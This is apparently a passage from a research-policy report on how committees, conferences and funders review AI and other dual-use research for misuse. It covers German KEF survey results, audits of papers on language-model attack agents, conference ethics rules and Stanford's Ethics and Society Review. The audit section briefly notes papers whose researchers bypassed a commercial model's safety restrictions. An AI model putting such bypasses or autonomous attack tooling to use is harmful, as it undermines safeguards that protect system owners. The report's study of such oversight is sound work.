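The KEFs cleared at least seven of the 30 projects without conditions and eleven with conditions. They advised against two entirely and partly discouraged two more. The published results show no clear vote for the remaining eight or so. Outright rejection is rare, at 7% of cases both in this survey and over the whole period, but more than half of the approvals came with conditions.

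The conditions in biology were specific, and were the kind of changes that a dual-use review is supposed to produce. KEFs told researchers to bring risky results from experiments with potentially pandemic pathogens back to them before publication, to restrict what they published, and not to create previously undescribed variants. In some cases a KEF recommended a higher biological safety level than the responsible state authority had required.

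The objections outside biology were mostly about partners. One of the two wholly negative votes was against an energy research project that the KEF regarded as clearly an arms cooperation, and the other was against a project whose Chinese partners were known to work with the Chinese military. A KEF partly discouraged developing simulation software because the work involved a US and Chinese company with close military ties. Twelve contact persons reported that their KEF had discussed international collaborations, and 16 committees had dealt with export control.

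None of the projects described in the results is an AI system that a stranger could download and use to cause harm. The contact persons named the field of 15 projects, two of them in computer science. They left the field blank for the other 15, probably for confidentiality, so between two and 17 projects were in computer science. Even 17 would be few for 59 committees over two years in which generative AI spread through nearly every discipline.

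### Visibility, staffing and delay

The survey asked contact persons to rate their committee's visibility within the institution from 0 (not visible at all) to 100 (very visible). The average was below 50, as in earlier rounds, and a quarter of them gave a rating below 30. These ratings came from the people responsible for making the committee known, not from researchers, so they don't measure the share of researchers who have heard of the KEF.

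Only half of the contact persons said that their institution had information about security-relevant research on a website, and just under a third mentioned public events or discussion groups. Of the 72, 24 reported training for employees and 14 knew of teaching on the subject. So a doctoral student who wondered whether a model was dangerous would have had trouble finding out whom to ask at perhaps half of these institutions.

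The questionnaire did not cover staff or budgets, but Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert write that the work is often not yet an established, continuous process and that institutions risk losing expertise. About a third of the institutions rely on a single commissioner. Low caseloads make this worse, since a committee that sees one case every four years has little chance to gain experience and finds it hard to argue for a budget.

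Research on ordinary ethics committees has found similar weaknesses. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, published *Looking before we leap* in 2022. The report drew on workshops in May 2021 with 42 people from public and private research institutions, and on eight interviews with specialists in research ethics and AI. It found that committee members were often unpaid volunteers without the time or training to examine an application fully, that researchers tended to see the committees as a compliance hurdle, and that much AI research was exempt from their review. The workshops took place before universities had to deal with modern chatbots, so they are better evidence of how committees are set up than of what they handle now.

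The problems remained two years later. Aliukonis, Gefenas and Lukaševičienė (2024), in *Proposals for adaptation of ethics review processes*, combined an analysis of gaps in ethics review with a survey of committee members and other ethics experts, reached through four European networks. The study is part of irecs, an EU-funded project on research ethics training, and covers AI in healthcare and three other technologies. It lists shortcomings including scarce resources, missing technical knowledge, a lack of specific guidelines and the limits of reviewing a project only before it starts. To fill the gap in expertise, it suggests adding AI specialists to medical ethics committees or setting up separate digital ethics committees.

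Neither study was designed to measure misuse review, and both questioned people who already work in or around ethics review. These people can describe well how a committee copes with the projects it receives, but they know much less about projects that nobody submits.

KEFs took between one week and three months to process a request. A week is no burden, but three months is a long time in AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the first commercial products for generating images from text appeared less than a year after the initial research. A group that expected to wait three months for a committee it had barely heard of would ask for a review only if it was quite worried about its project.

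### Are dangerous projects rare, or do they never arrive?

The Joint Committee sees the low numbers as good news. In its announcement of the 2024 report, the Leopoldina called security-relevant work of concern "a rare exception in academic research". This is plausible under the Joint Committee's narrow definition. Britta Siegmund, a DFG vice-president who co-chairs the committee, explained in Dreyer's interview *Militärforschung* (2026) that it chose this definition because anyone with enough imagination can find a security risk in almost any project. She added that few projects fall under such a strict definition.

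But the same interview also supports the opposite reading, that the KEFs see few projects because few researchers think of consulting them, and that the dangerous ones could be going ahead unexamined. Siegmund pointed out that the scientists who lead a project are responsible for it, and thought that many of them did not know this. People who do not know that the decision is theirs are unlikely to ask for help with it.

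The survey counts only the projects that reached the committees, so it cannot show what share of risky projects gets reviewed. Nobody knows how many projects should have been reviewed. If the 59 institutions had 40 such projects in 2022–23, the 30 cases in the survey would mean that the KEFs saw three-quarters of them and that the system works rather well. If there were 3,000, the same 30 cases would be only 1%.

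The questionnaire covers how many projects researchers submitted, how many of those the committee discussed as potentially security-relevant, and how it voted on each. It does not cover projects that researchers never submitted. Contact persons could not have answered a question about those reliably anyway, since a KEF has no list of all the research projects at its university. To learn about them, somebody would have to sample projects from the institution's records, whether or not researchers had submitted them, and have reviewers apply the KEFs' own key questions to each.

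The small share of negative votes also does not show that the projects the KEF never sees are safe. Those projects would be safer than the submitted ones if researchers reliably submitted their riskiest work. But careful researchers may submit harmless projects for reassurance while groups with doubtful ones keep quiet, in which case the unsubmitted projects would be riskier. Both probably happen, and the survey data do not show which is more common.

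The disagreement is partly about what to count. The claim that dangerous work is rare refers to research of concern, whereas the 124 cases are "security-relevant", a much wider class that includes doubtful partners and sponsors. Siegmund noted that international collaborations were not originally part of the Joint Committee's remit. So fewer than 124 of the cases are of concern, possibly far fewer, and Germany certainly has many more than 124 security-relevant projects. One can consistently believe that few AI projects could lead directly to a catastrophe and that researchers on hundreds of AI projects should have talked to a KEF.

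For AI, the second reading looks more likely. Two identified computer science cases in two years seem too few given the volume of AI research, and fewer than half of the language researchers in the 2022 survey often thought about misuse. The committees' low visibility could also explain why researchers bring them so few projects, even if nobody is hiding anything. This evidence doesn't show how many of the missing projects were seriously dangerous, though, and the Joint Committee may well be right that few were.

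In a recent scandal, a security problem came to light without any visible involvement of a KEF. CISPA, a publicly funded centre for information security in Saarbrücken, came under a special audit in 2026 over its links with China. According to Handelsblatt's *Forschungssicherheit*, security problems there had been a topic since at least 2023, and the security authorities had repeatedly issued warnings, but the supervisory board reportedly had no majority for acting on them. The affair led politicians from the governing parties to demand binding security rules for research institutions, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Koalition will neue Regeln für Forschungs-Kooperationen mit China* (2026). Neither account mentions a KEF, and the audit report is classified, so we cannot say that a committee missed the case. It also concerns staff and partners more than the misuse of a published result.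 Still, most of the KEFs' objections outside biology were about partners with military ties, and here the concerns seem to have circulated among board members and officials for years.

### Projects that arrive under another heading

A third possibility is that a risky project may go before a committee that isn't looking for misuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists several controversial AI studies that passed institutional ethics review, including image-recognition systems that claimed to detect whether people were homosexual or criminal. A government that persecutes gay people could use the first kind to try to identify them. The committees had the power to stop these studies, but their job was to review the treatment of research subjects.

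The remedy here takes fairly little extra work, because the committee already has the project file. At least 30 German research institutions use checklists or key questions when they approve or advise on projects, and some of these cover misuse. For example, the ethics form of the informatics department at the University of Hamburg includes questions about general misuse and military use, as well as test subjects and data protection. Researchers who fill it in have to think about misuse even if the danger had never occurred to them.

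One training course suggests that ethics committee members can spot potential misuse when prompted. In *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics*, Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025) describe a three-hour course they ran for committee members in France and South Africa. Participants received a checklist with a chapter on cybersecurity and biosecurity, then reviewed three invented projects. One was a generative model for drug design that predicted how viruses would mutate and simulated hypothetical variants, and biosecurity ranked as the foremost concern about it. This is weak evidence, because the exercise was written to raise the issue and the checklist pointed to it. But Aucouturier and Grinbaum also write that committees do not systematically evaluate AI-related biosafety today, and the lack of a prompt would explain that at least as well as a lack of ability.

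National ethics committees have not filled the gap. For *Oversight of Dual-Use Research*, Guraiib, Ross and colleagues (2024) searched the World Health Organization's database of national ethics committees for publications on dual-use research or the misuse of the life sciences, and gathered more documents from the committees' websites and personal contacts. They found that national ethics committees had guided policy or assessed dual-use risks in only a limited number of countries. Recommendations from those countries include a coordinated national oversight mechanism with ethics committees as an expert resource. A document search will miss confidential advice, and some countries may have given the task to another body, so a lack of documents from an ethics committee does not prove that nobody is assessing the risks. But the study covers the life sciences, where concern about dual use is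 oldest, and national committees are unlikely to be doing more about AI.

### After the vote

The survey also does not cover what researchers do with the advice. Its questions about each case end with the vote and the reasons for it, so the results do not show whether the eleven groups that received conditions in 2022–23 met them, or whether the two projects that KEFs advised against went ahead. A negative vote is not binding, so the nine in the records do not establish how many projects were abandoned.

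Some conditions are easier to check than others. If a KEF asks to see risky results before publication, it will notice when a paper it never saw appears, provided somebody is watching for it. It is much harder to check from outside whether a laboratory has refrained from making new variants. For AI, a KEF could use a quick search to check whether researchers had released a model's code, but not whether a research group was limiting who used the model internally.

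In one engineering project, the outside funder's terms made the work look like contract research with a clear dual-use orientation, so the KEF recommended further coordination with the institution's board and with the federal ministry that can give the institution orders. This brought the case to people who could stop the project, but the published results do not include their decision.

Aucouturier and Grinbaum want ethics committees to include AI specialists who stay in touch with a project team and make sure that it follows the committee's recommendations. They also warn that committees without extra resources could become overburdened and review projects less well. For the KEFs, the extra work would be modest at present, with only eleven sets of conditions to check in two years. The Joint Committee could begin by asking in its next survey whether researchers met the conditions of earlier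 votes. Its mandate runs until 2030, which leaves time for at least one more survey.

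## Audits of published papers and of conference ethics rules

A committee's records cover only the projects people bring to it. But most academic projects end in a paper, whether or not the team consulted anyone, so an auditor can read the papers and count how many teams report doing something about misuse.

Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited published papers on programs in which a language model plans and carries out attacks on computer systems, largely by itself. Security researchers build such programs to find weaknesses before criminals do, but anyone who obtains one could use it against a system whose owner never agreed to a test. Few areas of AI research have a more obvious potential for misuse, so if researchers take precautions without being told to, we would expect them to do so in this one.

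### What researchers report when no rule requires it

The audit covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026. Happe and Cito found 35 through a keyword search of Scopus, a database of academic publications. They found the other 19, all preprints, among works citing two early papers in the field, one of which is their own. They kept only papers whose main contribution was a working attack program that the team had tested. Happe then coded each paper on eleven points, such as whether the team mentioned dual use and whether it had released its code. Two language models coded the same papers as a check, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

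| What the team reported | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Measures to keep the experiment itself safe | 91% |
| Potential for dual use | 57% |
| Release of the code or the attack instructions | 50% |
| A concrete countermeasure against misuse | 15% |
| Withholding the code, or restricting access, for security reasons | 7% |

A countermeasure counted as concrete if the team told a company about a weakness it found, held back its code for security reasons, or advised defenders on this kind of attacker. General advice on securing a computer did not count. Of the 31 teams that recognised dual-use potential, 24 (77%) reported no concrete countermeasure, and 15 (48%) reported no countermeasure at all.

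Nearly all of these teams described precautions, such as isolating the test system or having a person approve each command. Those precautions protect the laboratory from the program, but they do nothing once a stranger is running it. Teams that released code or instructions were more likely to mention dual use (70%) than those that released neither (44%), so awareness of the risk did not go together with keeping the program private.

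These papers rarely mention ethics committees. Happe and Cito identified nine studies that might have needed an ethics review because they involved people or outside systems or ran over the public internet, but none of the teams reported one. One other team mentioned an ethical screening that had found no review necessary. In another group of nine papers, the researchers had bypassed a commercial model's safety restrictions, and none reported telling the company.

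### What an audit of text misses

A team may use a safeguard without mentioning it in its paper, and Happe and Cito describe what they found as a gap in reporting. In 43% of the papers, the team did not mention whether its code was available. Some of those teams may have kept it private because they feared misuse. Happe and Cito therefore ran a very charitable count, in which they treated every such omission as a deliberate safeguard and also counted general advice as a countermeasure. This raised the share of papers with a countermeasure from 15% to 70%.

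The range is wide, but the true figure is probably closer to the low end. A team that withheld its code for safety has good reason to tell reviewers, and a lot of academic code stays private because nobody cleaned it up for release.

Statements can also be empty. Of the 31 teams, 12 "recognised" dual use only by mentioning it, without giving a concrete example or consequence. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025), a review of 25 prominent papers, includes a deliberately useless ethics statement to illustrate the problem. In it, the researchers say that they obtained the papers legally and probably infringed no copyright by quoting them. This statement would pass an audit that checked only for the presence of an ethics section.

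Surveying researchers can reveal some precautions that audits of papers miss. In the *Thorny Roses* survey of language researchers, the most common precaution (22.7%) was to pick tasks that seemed hard to misuse. An audit of papers could not detect this, because researchers don't publish the projects they decided against. Only 48 of the 256 people who began the survey finished it, which weakens its findings. Of those 48, only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support in preventing misuse.

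*Thorny Roses* also proposes a checklist of eight questions for authors to answer when they submit a paper. The first is whether they have explained what their code, data or models are for. The next four are whether somebody could use these for surveillance, military purposes, oppression or manipulation. The last three concern prevention, and the final one is whether the institution's ethics board reviewed the work for dual use and approved it. If a conference put this final question to every author, they would have a reason to find out whether their university has a committee that does such reviews, and a German university quite possibly does.

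ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for the main language-technology conferences, uses a checklist that asks whether authors have discussed the potential risks of their work. In its guidance, the service tells them to consider dual use. It asks about ethics boards only where researchers collected data from people. Authors may answer "no" to any question if they give a justification. The service rejects submissions that systematically leave out the relevant sections or justifications, but it does not penalise authors for having done nothing about a risk.

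### From impact statements to a checklist at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began the best-known experiment with compulsory statements by requiring every submission to include a section on the work's broader impact, including harmful uses. Ashurst, Hine, Sedille and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed the statements from all of that year's papers. Around 10% of the papers effectively opted out, for example by calling the requirement "not applicable", and authors tended to write more about benefits than harms.

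The ethics review had more force than the impact statements themselves. Reviewers could flag a paper, and if its technical reviews were strong, the conference passed it to ethics advisers. Prunkl, Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that 13 papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data. It therefore intervened on most of the papers referred to the advisers, but these were very few, and revising an impact section does not make a model harder to misuse.

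NeurIPS replaced its broader impact statement with a checklist in 2021 and adopted a Code of Ethics in April 2023. The current *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) requires authors to complete the checklist but not to write a separate section on broader impacts. Two of the questions are whether the research conforms to the code and whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. A one-sentence answer can be enough. *ARA* (2026), a paper on automated checks of reproducibility, answers the first question by stating that the team has reviewed and followed the code. That may be all the detail needed for that paper, but a team with a dangerous model could write the same sentence.

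The code itself is more demanding. It calls for safeguards on the release of models with a high risk of misuse. Its reading list on dual use contains only the toxic-molecule paper. Penalties for a violation include rejecting a paper, revoking its published status and informing the researchers' home institutions.

In practice the conference enforces its ethics rules gently. Ethics reviewers only advise the program chairs, who run the selection of papers and make the decisions. Similarly, at Jülich the committee advises and the board can prohibit. NeurIPS's *2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers* describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive, and mentions that in the rare past cases of rejection the conference invited the authors to revise and resubmit.

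A comparison of two large AI conferences suggests that a compulsory form may change what researchers do. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to identify conference papers with human participants. At NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022, 53.6% of these papers reported an independent ethical review, against 9.9% at AAAI from 2021 to 2023. NeurIPS asked about such approval on its checklist, which may partly explain the difference. But the two conferences attract different researchers, and a form could raise reporting without raising the number of reviews. Universities also already had boards that were obliged to review research on people, whereas researchers asked about misuse would often have no committee to consult.

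### Security conferences and the compulsory ethics section

*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski, Dralle and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study, examines the four leading computer security conferences. The team read 99 calls for papers and interviewed 20 researchers between April 2025 and January 2026. Ten were senior, most of whom had chaired a program or ethics committee, and ten were junior, mostly doctoral students. People who care about ethics were presumably more willing to talk, so the interviews are better evidence of how the rules work than of what researchers in general think.

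Two of the senior interviewees recalled a service that researchers could consult if they had ethical questions about a paper. It closed, partly because few people were interested and partly because the teams with serious problems might not be the ones who think about ethics beforehand. The KEF system has the same weakness, in a different country and discipline. Publicity may also have been part of the service's problem, though the evidence is thin because it rests on two recollections. Three of the junior researchers wanted to consult ethics committees early, which is roughly what the service had offered, but at least four senior ones thought the committees had no capacity for it.

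Making ethics sections compulsory had more effect, at least on what people wrote. In 2024, only 28.3% of the papers accepted at the USENIX Security Symposium, one of the four conferences, contained any of the ethics terms that Hantke and colleagues searched for. For 2025, USENIX required an ethics section in every submission. A key reason, Hantke and colleagues report, was that the papers with the worst problems come from people who don't realise that ethics applies to them, so a voluntary section would miss those papers.

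More than half of the interviewees said that writing such a section made them reflect on their work, and one said they had thought more about ethics for this conference than for any other. Two junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or having a language model write it. A reader of the finished papers would struggle to tell which sections involved real reflection.

Enforcement caused the most anger. In the first round for 2025, the conference rejected more than 20% of submissions on formal grounds, mainly because the ethics section was missing. One chair reported that almost everyone they talked to hated the new rule, largely because of these rejections. Another senior researcher feared that strict enforcement would produce minimal compliance, much as complicated password rules lead people to reuse weak passwords. Half of the interviewees complained that the guidelines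 changed every year, while others said that authors are responsible for reading the rules. A conference uses its authority badly if it rejects a harmless paper for a missing heading but accepts a risky one with a paragraph of boilerplate.

Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences and found that all six reserved the right to reject papers over ethics. Two required a titled ethics section in every paper. Only USENIX Security required every author to list mitigations or, failing that, any remaining risks. No conference required every paper to discuss misuse. Happe and Cito expect that authors will be able to meet most of these rules by documenting harms without preventing any.

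USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), issued in July for the 2027 symposium, has since changed the ethics appendix from mandatory to "strongly encouraged". Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every submission, and the conference may reject papers on ethical grounds. But the organisers expect most papers to need little ethical analysis and want authors to focus on cases with new or substantial risks, so authors must once again notice those risks themselves.

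The open science appendix, by contrast, remains compulsory. Acceptance depends on publishing any code and data that can be made public, although authors may withhold material that attackers could use. Authors must therefore explain why they are keeping a dangerous program private, but they need not discuss a decision to release one unless a reviewer asks.

### Rejection as a penalty

Unlike most dual-use committees, conferences have a penalty that researchers fear. They can reject papers, and careers in computer science depend heavily on publishing at a few top conferences. Hantke and colleagues found broad agreement that the right to reject is essential. Conferences also reach company researchers and people in countries without ethics boards.

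However, the penalty of rejection comes late. By the time a reviewer sees a paper, the team has built the model and run the experiments. They may also have posted a preprint, which NeurIPS and USENIX both allow before the decision. If they released the code with it, rejection means they lose the prestige of acceptance, but the code remains online.

A rejected team can also submit its paper elsewhere. One interviewee had seen a paper appear at one leading security conference after another had rejected it on ethical grounds. IEEE S&P, also among the four, makes teams wait a year before resubmitting a rejected paper there, but the rule doesn't cover other venues. Two interviewees were unworried, because a paper in a minor venue has little impact and does little for a career. That is a fair point about researchers' incentives, but the venue makes no difference to someone who wants to misuse a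 program.

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied what happens to papers after rejection. They used ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. Reviewers there flagged 2,498 submissions for ethics review between 2022 and 2026, and 1,857 of these were rejected or withdrawn. The team traced 446 of those to later public versions, which they compared with the original submissions.

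In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, and in 153 they had mainly changed how they discussed it, which together make up 83% of cases. In the other 76 (17%) they had changed the relevant methods or procedures, for example by adding safety tests, removing identifying details or restricting access to data. Nishi and colleagues also read 25 complete review histories and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected.

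The 17% covers flags for six kinds of ethical concern, not only dual use. It may understate the flags' influence, since authors who abandoned a project over a flag left no later version to find, or overstate it, since some of the 76 teams could have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. Some flags may also have been mistaken, in which case leaving the method alone was the right response. In most of the 25 histories, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern. Even so, if flags regularly redirected research, more than one in six of these papers should show a change in method.

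Nishi and colleagues propose that when authors resubmit a paper to a new conference, they disclose any earlier ethics flags in confidence. An independent ethics reviewer there would then check whether the concern still stands, without being bound by the first opinion. If conferences cooperate and authors answer honestly, this would make it harder to escape an objection by changing venue, but it would not affect code that is already public.

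They also suggest requiring a short ethics submission before the main work begins, as a condition for submitting the full paper later. This suits dual-use risk better than the other proposals for conferences because the team faces the threat of rejection while it can still change its plans, much as it does when a funder asks about risk before it pays. The obstacle is labour, since an early check would have to cover every project and not only those that reviewers now flag. ICLR reviewers flagged 1,100 papers in 2026, up from 107 in 2022, and NeurIPS already has to recruit volunteers for its ethics reviews, at up to five papers each.

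## Trials of compulsory review by funders and research institutions

A funder can ask about misuse before the work begins, while the team can still change its plans and has a strong reason to answer. An employer can do the same with its staff. If either requires review, the reviewers no longer depend on researchers to notice risks and volunteer them. The best-documented trial of this approach for AI research has been running at Stanford University since 2020.

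### How the Stanford review works

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) releases grant money to the university's researchers only after they complete an Ethics and Society Review. The idea came from Michael Bernstein, a Stanford computer scientist. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, he traces it to an email from the philosopher Debra Satz, who remarked that IRBs focus on risks to human subjects and leave out those to human society.

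Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year. Each team submits a short statement, often a single page, with its grant proposal. The first part sets out the main risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. The second states principles that anyone in the field should follow to reduce those risks and explains how the team's own design applies them. Researchers have to consider what would happen if somebody else built on their work or a company copied it. The organisers added the second part because researchers tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

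HAI judges scientific merit first and sends the ethics panel only the proposals it would like to fund, so the panel spends no time on projects that would fail anyway. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from roughly the same field and one with a different perspective. The members came from nine departments, including computer science, medicine, philosophy and history. Each reader writes comments and scores their concern from 1 to 5, but the researchers never see the score. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which teams have to reply.

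Every team receives anonymous comments from the reviewers. Some also learn that the panel will recommend their project straight away. The others must respond, and a chair of the panel handles the correspondence or arranges a meeting. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the researchers' written replies, including any promises of specific safeguards, are added to their original statement, and the exchange takes one to two weeks. Only the fastest German KEFs are as quick.

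After its review, the panel sends its recommendation to HAI. It may advise against funding a project, but HAI kept the final decision. The panel therefore has no more formal power than a KEF, though in practice it has much more, because it advises the people who control the money, whereas a KEF mainly advises the researchers whose project it has criticised.

### What the first year turned up

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants, which pay for early-stage ideas. It asked all six large-grant teams and ten of the seed-grant teams to respond to its concerns. Three of the seed-grant teams went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals, although at least one member would have liked to veto several.

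One panel at Stanford therefore examined more projects in a year than the 30 that German KEFs reported for 2022 and 2023 together. However, the comparison overstates how much Stanford reviewed for misuse, because its panel also considers bias, job losses and other unrelated harms. Bernstein and colleagues broke down the issues for the 35 seed grants, counting the panel's concerns only where the researchers had not already raised them.

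| Issue | Proposals in which researchers raised it | Proposals in which the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters that belong before an IRB | 14 | 6 |
| Involving affected people in the design | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

Misuse came up for 18 of the 35 proposals if the panel's eight dual-use concerns all related to projects whose teams had not mentioned it. In that case, eight teams missed a risk of misuse even though a form asked them about harm to society and they knew a panel would read their answers. They would have had no reason to take that risk to a voluntary committee.

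The panel did less well at reducing the risks it found. One seed project aimed to build models that interpret remote-sensing data, such as satellite images, for environmental purposes. The researchers acknowledged that authoritarian states could use the models for mass surveillance, but thought this unlikely because such states already had the resources to collect their own data. They promised to work only on sustainability. The panel welcomed a plan for an accompanying forensic model and objected that naming a malicious use does nothing to prevent it, but let the project through without requiring a reply.

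Another team wanted to develop noninvasive sensors to measure stress at work. It recognised that repressive governments and oppressive employers might be interested in the technology, but at first promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the team explained how it would protect its own data. This did not address what others might do with the technology outside the laboratory. The panel finally accepted a commitment to explain the privacy-preserving parts of the design in every paper. This might influence how other engineers build such sensors, but it would do little to stop an employer who wanted to spy on staff.

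Bernstein and colleagues see the panel's job as coaching researchers more than blocking projects, and they did not expect it to remove every risk. That was probably the right approach for most of the 41 projects. It offers less protection against a rare project whose results would let anyone who downloaded them cause harm, because a panel that has never refused a project may find it hard to refuse one.

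### Did the review change the research?

Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey after the review. Of those who answered, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design, as did 67% of those whom the panel had asked to respond. The 58% figure is very uncertain because there were so few answers, and Stanford University gives it a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%.

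All the respondents were willing to submit to the review again, but 37% of those whose projects had passed without a reply would do so only if required, even though their review had been the least burdensome. Everyone who had gone through the longer exchange would do so voluntarily, perhaps because they had got more out of it. Of all respondents, 73% also thought that the review made public criticism of their project less likely, which gives them a self-interested reason to take part.

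The interviews suggest a more modest effect on research designs. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change they had made. One of them, who worked on buildings and well-being, was considering making privacy the main research question. Another had altered the project's approach to privacy and dual use. Six were too early in their projects to point to a change but expected one. Five thought the review had made no difference, and the last had already collected the data the panel was worried about.

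Some of the benefit came before the panel read anything. One engineer described a two-hour session in which the team tried to think of harmful uses for its technology, because it did not want to be embarrassed by missing something obvious. Requiring a statement that someone will read seems to be an easy way to get researchers to think about misuse. Several interviewees wanted more help with the next step, such as worked examples or an indication of how serious each problem was.

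All of this evidence comes from researchers judging their own projects. There was no control group, and Bernstein and colleagues did not know how the participants had thought about ethics beforehand. A few had applied to the programme because of the review, so they were probably more sympathetic to it than the average computer scientist. Those who found the review a waste of time may also be overrepresented among the 12 projects that did not answer. The setting was also not typical, because the university was rich and had its own AI institute and many philosophers, historians and anthropologists.

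The survey also measured whether designs changed, which does not show whether the results became harder to misuse. To find that out, outside experts would have to compare the code, models and data each team released with its original plan, and ideally do the same for similar projects that had not gone through the review.

### The programme since 2021

The review continued after its trial. Stanford HAI (2024) reported in a submission to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large American public funder of research, that by November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers. The Stanford Daily reported that the programme had begun to expand beyond HAI and that researchers had asked the panel for advice outside the grant process. The requirement remains in the call for Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, which offers about 25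 awards of up to $75,000. One of the three pages of each proposal is for the ethics statement, and the panel's recommendation is among the selection criteria.

Potential misuse has come up in 61% of HAI projects, second only to bias (80%). The panel counts misuse much more broadly than the German definition of research of concern. It includes, for example, the possibility that an insurer could use a cancer diagnosis tool to justify denying claims. Even so, at that rate, a funder that sent every project with some potential for misuse to a full committee would be sending most of its AI projects.

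In one Stanford project that closely resembled the toxic-molecule case, researchers proposed an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. They realised from examples in the instructions for the ethics statement that somebody could use it to design poisons, a risk that Urbina and colleagues had at first missed. The researchers offered to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel encouraged them to go further because the tool would attract malicious users.

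The team then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. It went back to the panel for more help, which prompted the panel to start developing a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. The compulsory review was therefore good at detecting the problem but less able to offer a solution, because nobody had yet worked out what safeguards would be sufficient for such a tool. A KEF or any other committee would have had the same difficulty.

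If no feasible safeguard is good enough, the panel explains to the team why the risks outweigh the benefits and informs the funder. Stanford HAI does not report how often this has happened.

Checks after the award appear to be the weakest part of the system. In 2021, Bernstein and colleagues planned to have teams report each year on changes that affected their ethics statements. The 2026 call asks for a final report within 30 days of the end of a project, covering findings, impact, future plans and publications, but not the safeguards the team promised. A group that had agreed to restrict access to a model could post it online a year later, and HAI might never notice. Adding a question about safeguards to the final report would be an easy improvement.

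Stanford HAI proposed a lighter version in its submission to the NSF. Applicants already have to describe how their work could benefit society, and the NSF could have them describe potential harms in the same section. It could also add one or two reviewers with relevant expertise to its existing panels, which might take less time than building a separate process. This would extend the duty far beyond one campus, but would probably lose much of the exchange between reviewers and researchers, which those who went through it at Stanford seemed to value.

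### Research institutions that make consultation compulsory

Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, uses its authority as an employer to require staff to consult a committee on security-relevant projects. Its external funding department is a sensible place to check compliance because outside money normally passes through such an office, so the department's staff can notice projects that researchers have not reported. But they are administrators, and would more easily spot an arms manufacturer among the sponsors than a dangerous capability in a machine-learning proposal. They might also never see projects funded from the centre's own budget.

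One KEF rejected an energy research project as an arms cooperation. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert do not name the institution, but under Jülich's rules its executive board would have had to make the final decision on whether the project went ahead, whereas under the usual rules the researchers could have continued against the committee's advice.

A board, however, wants grant income and good relations with partners, so it may be tempted to overrule a committee that threatens either. It also has more to lose from a scandal than an individual researcher does. Universities may find Jülich's model hard to copy, because the centre is a state-owned company whose scientists are employees, whereas German professors are more independent of their university's leadership.

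KU Leuven in Belgium reportedly goes further, with a dual-use committee that gives formal, binding evaluations. Binding evaluations would remove the board's discretion and leave the decision with people who have examined the project. They would also make the committee's competence more important, since a mistaken refusal would stop legitimate research unless researchers could appeal. There seems to be no published evaluation of the Jülich or Leuven arrangement to compare with Stanford's.

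Most German committees still review a project only if the researchers apply. At the University of Tübingen's *Kommission für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung (Dual Use)*, a committee of the science faculty, applying is voluntary. Applicants must identify the relevant risks themselves and apply three months before the work starts, a period in which an AI group could finish a small project.

Review by a committee that acts only on request can become compulsory in practice if a funder asks for the committee's opinion. The JRF, an association of research institutes in North Rhine-Westphalia, set up a joint ethics committee in 2021, partly because funders increasingly demanded a committee's vote. The JRF's institutes are legally independent and generally could not use the universities' committees. The joint committee acts only on request, but researchers whose grants depend on its vote have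 little choice about requesting one.

### What other funders demand

Public funders in Germany and the European Union already ask about misuse, but they differ on who must review the answers. The table compares their rules with those of Stanford and Jülich.

| | Duty to submit for review | What happens to the recommendation | Who checks | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Yes, for every proposal it wants to fund | HAI decides whether to release the grant | A faculty panel | Work with other funding or none |
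| Jülich | Yes, if the project is security-relevant | The executive board decides | The external funding department, among others | Projects that nobody recognises as security-relevant |
| DFG | Self-assessment; a KEF only if local rules require it | The DFG considers it in its funding decision | The applicant, then the DFG's panels | Projects in which the applicant sees no direct risk |
| German research ministry, in some calls | Yes, if the institution has a KEF | The applicant documents it in the proposal | The applicant and the KEF | Other calls, and institutions without a KEF |
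| Horizon Europe | Yes, beginning with a self-assessment | The EU can withdraw funding if a project does not meet its requirements | The applicant, then ethics experts | Work without EU money |

#### The DFG

In instructions quoted in TU Chemnitz's *Leitfaden KEF*, the DFG tells applicants to check for signs that others could directly misuse their results for significantly harmful purposes. If there are any, applicants must describe the balance of risk and benefit and how they plan to reduce the risk. The DFG's scientific panels then discuss these projects with particular attention. But the procedure starts with the applicant's own judgement and covers only direct misuse, which leaves out most general AI methods.

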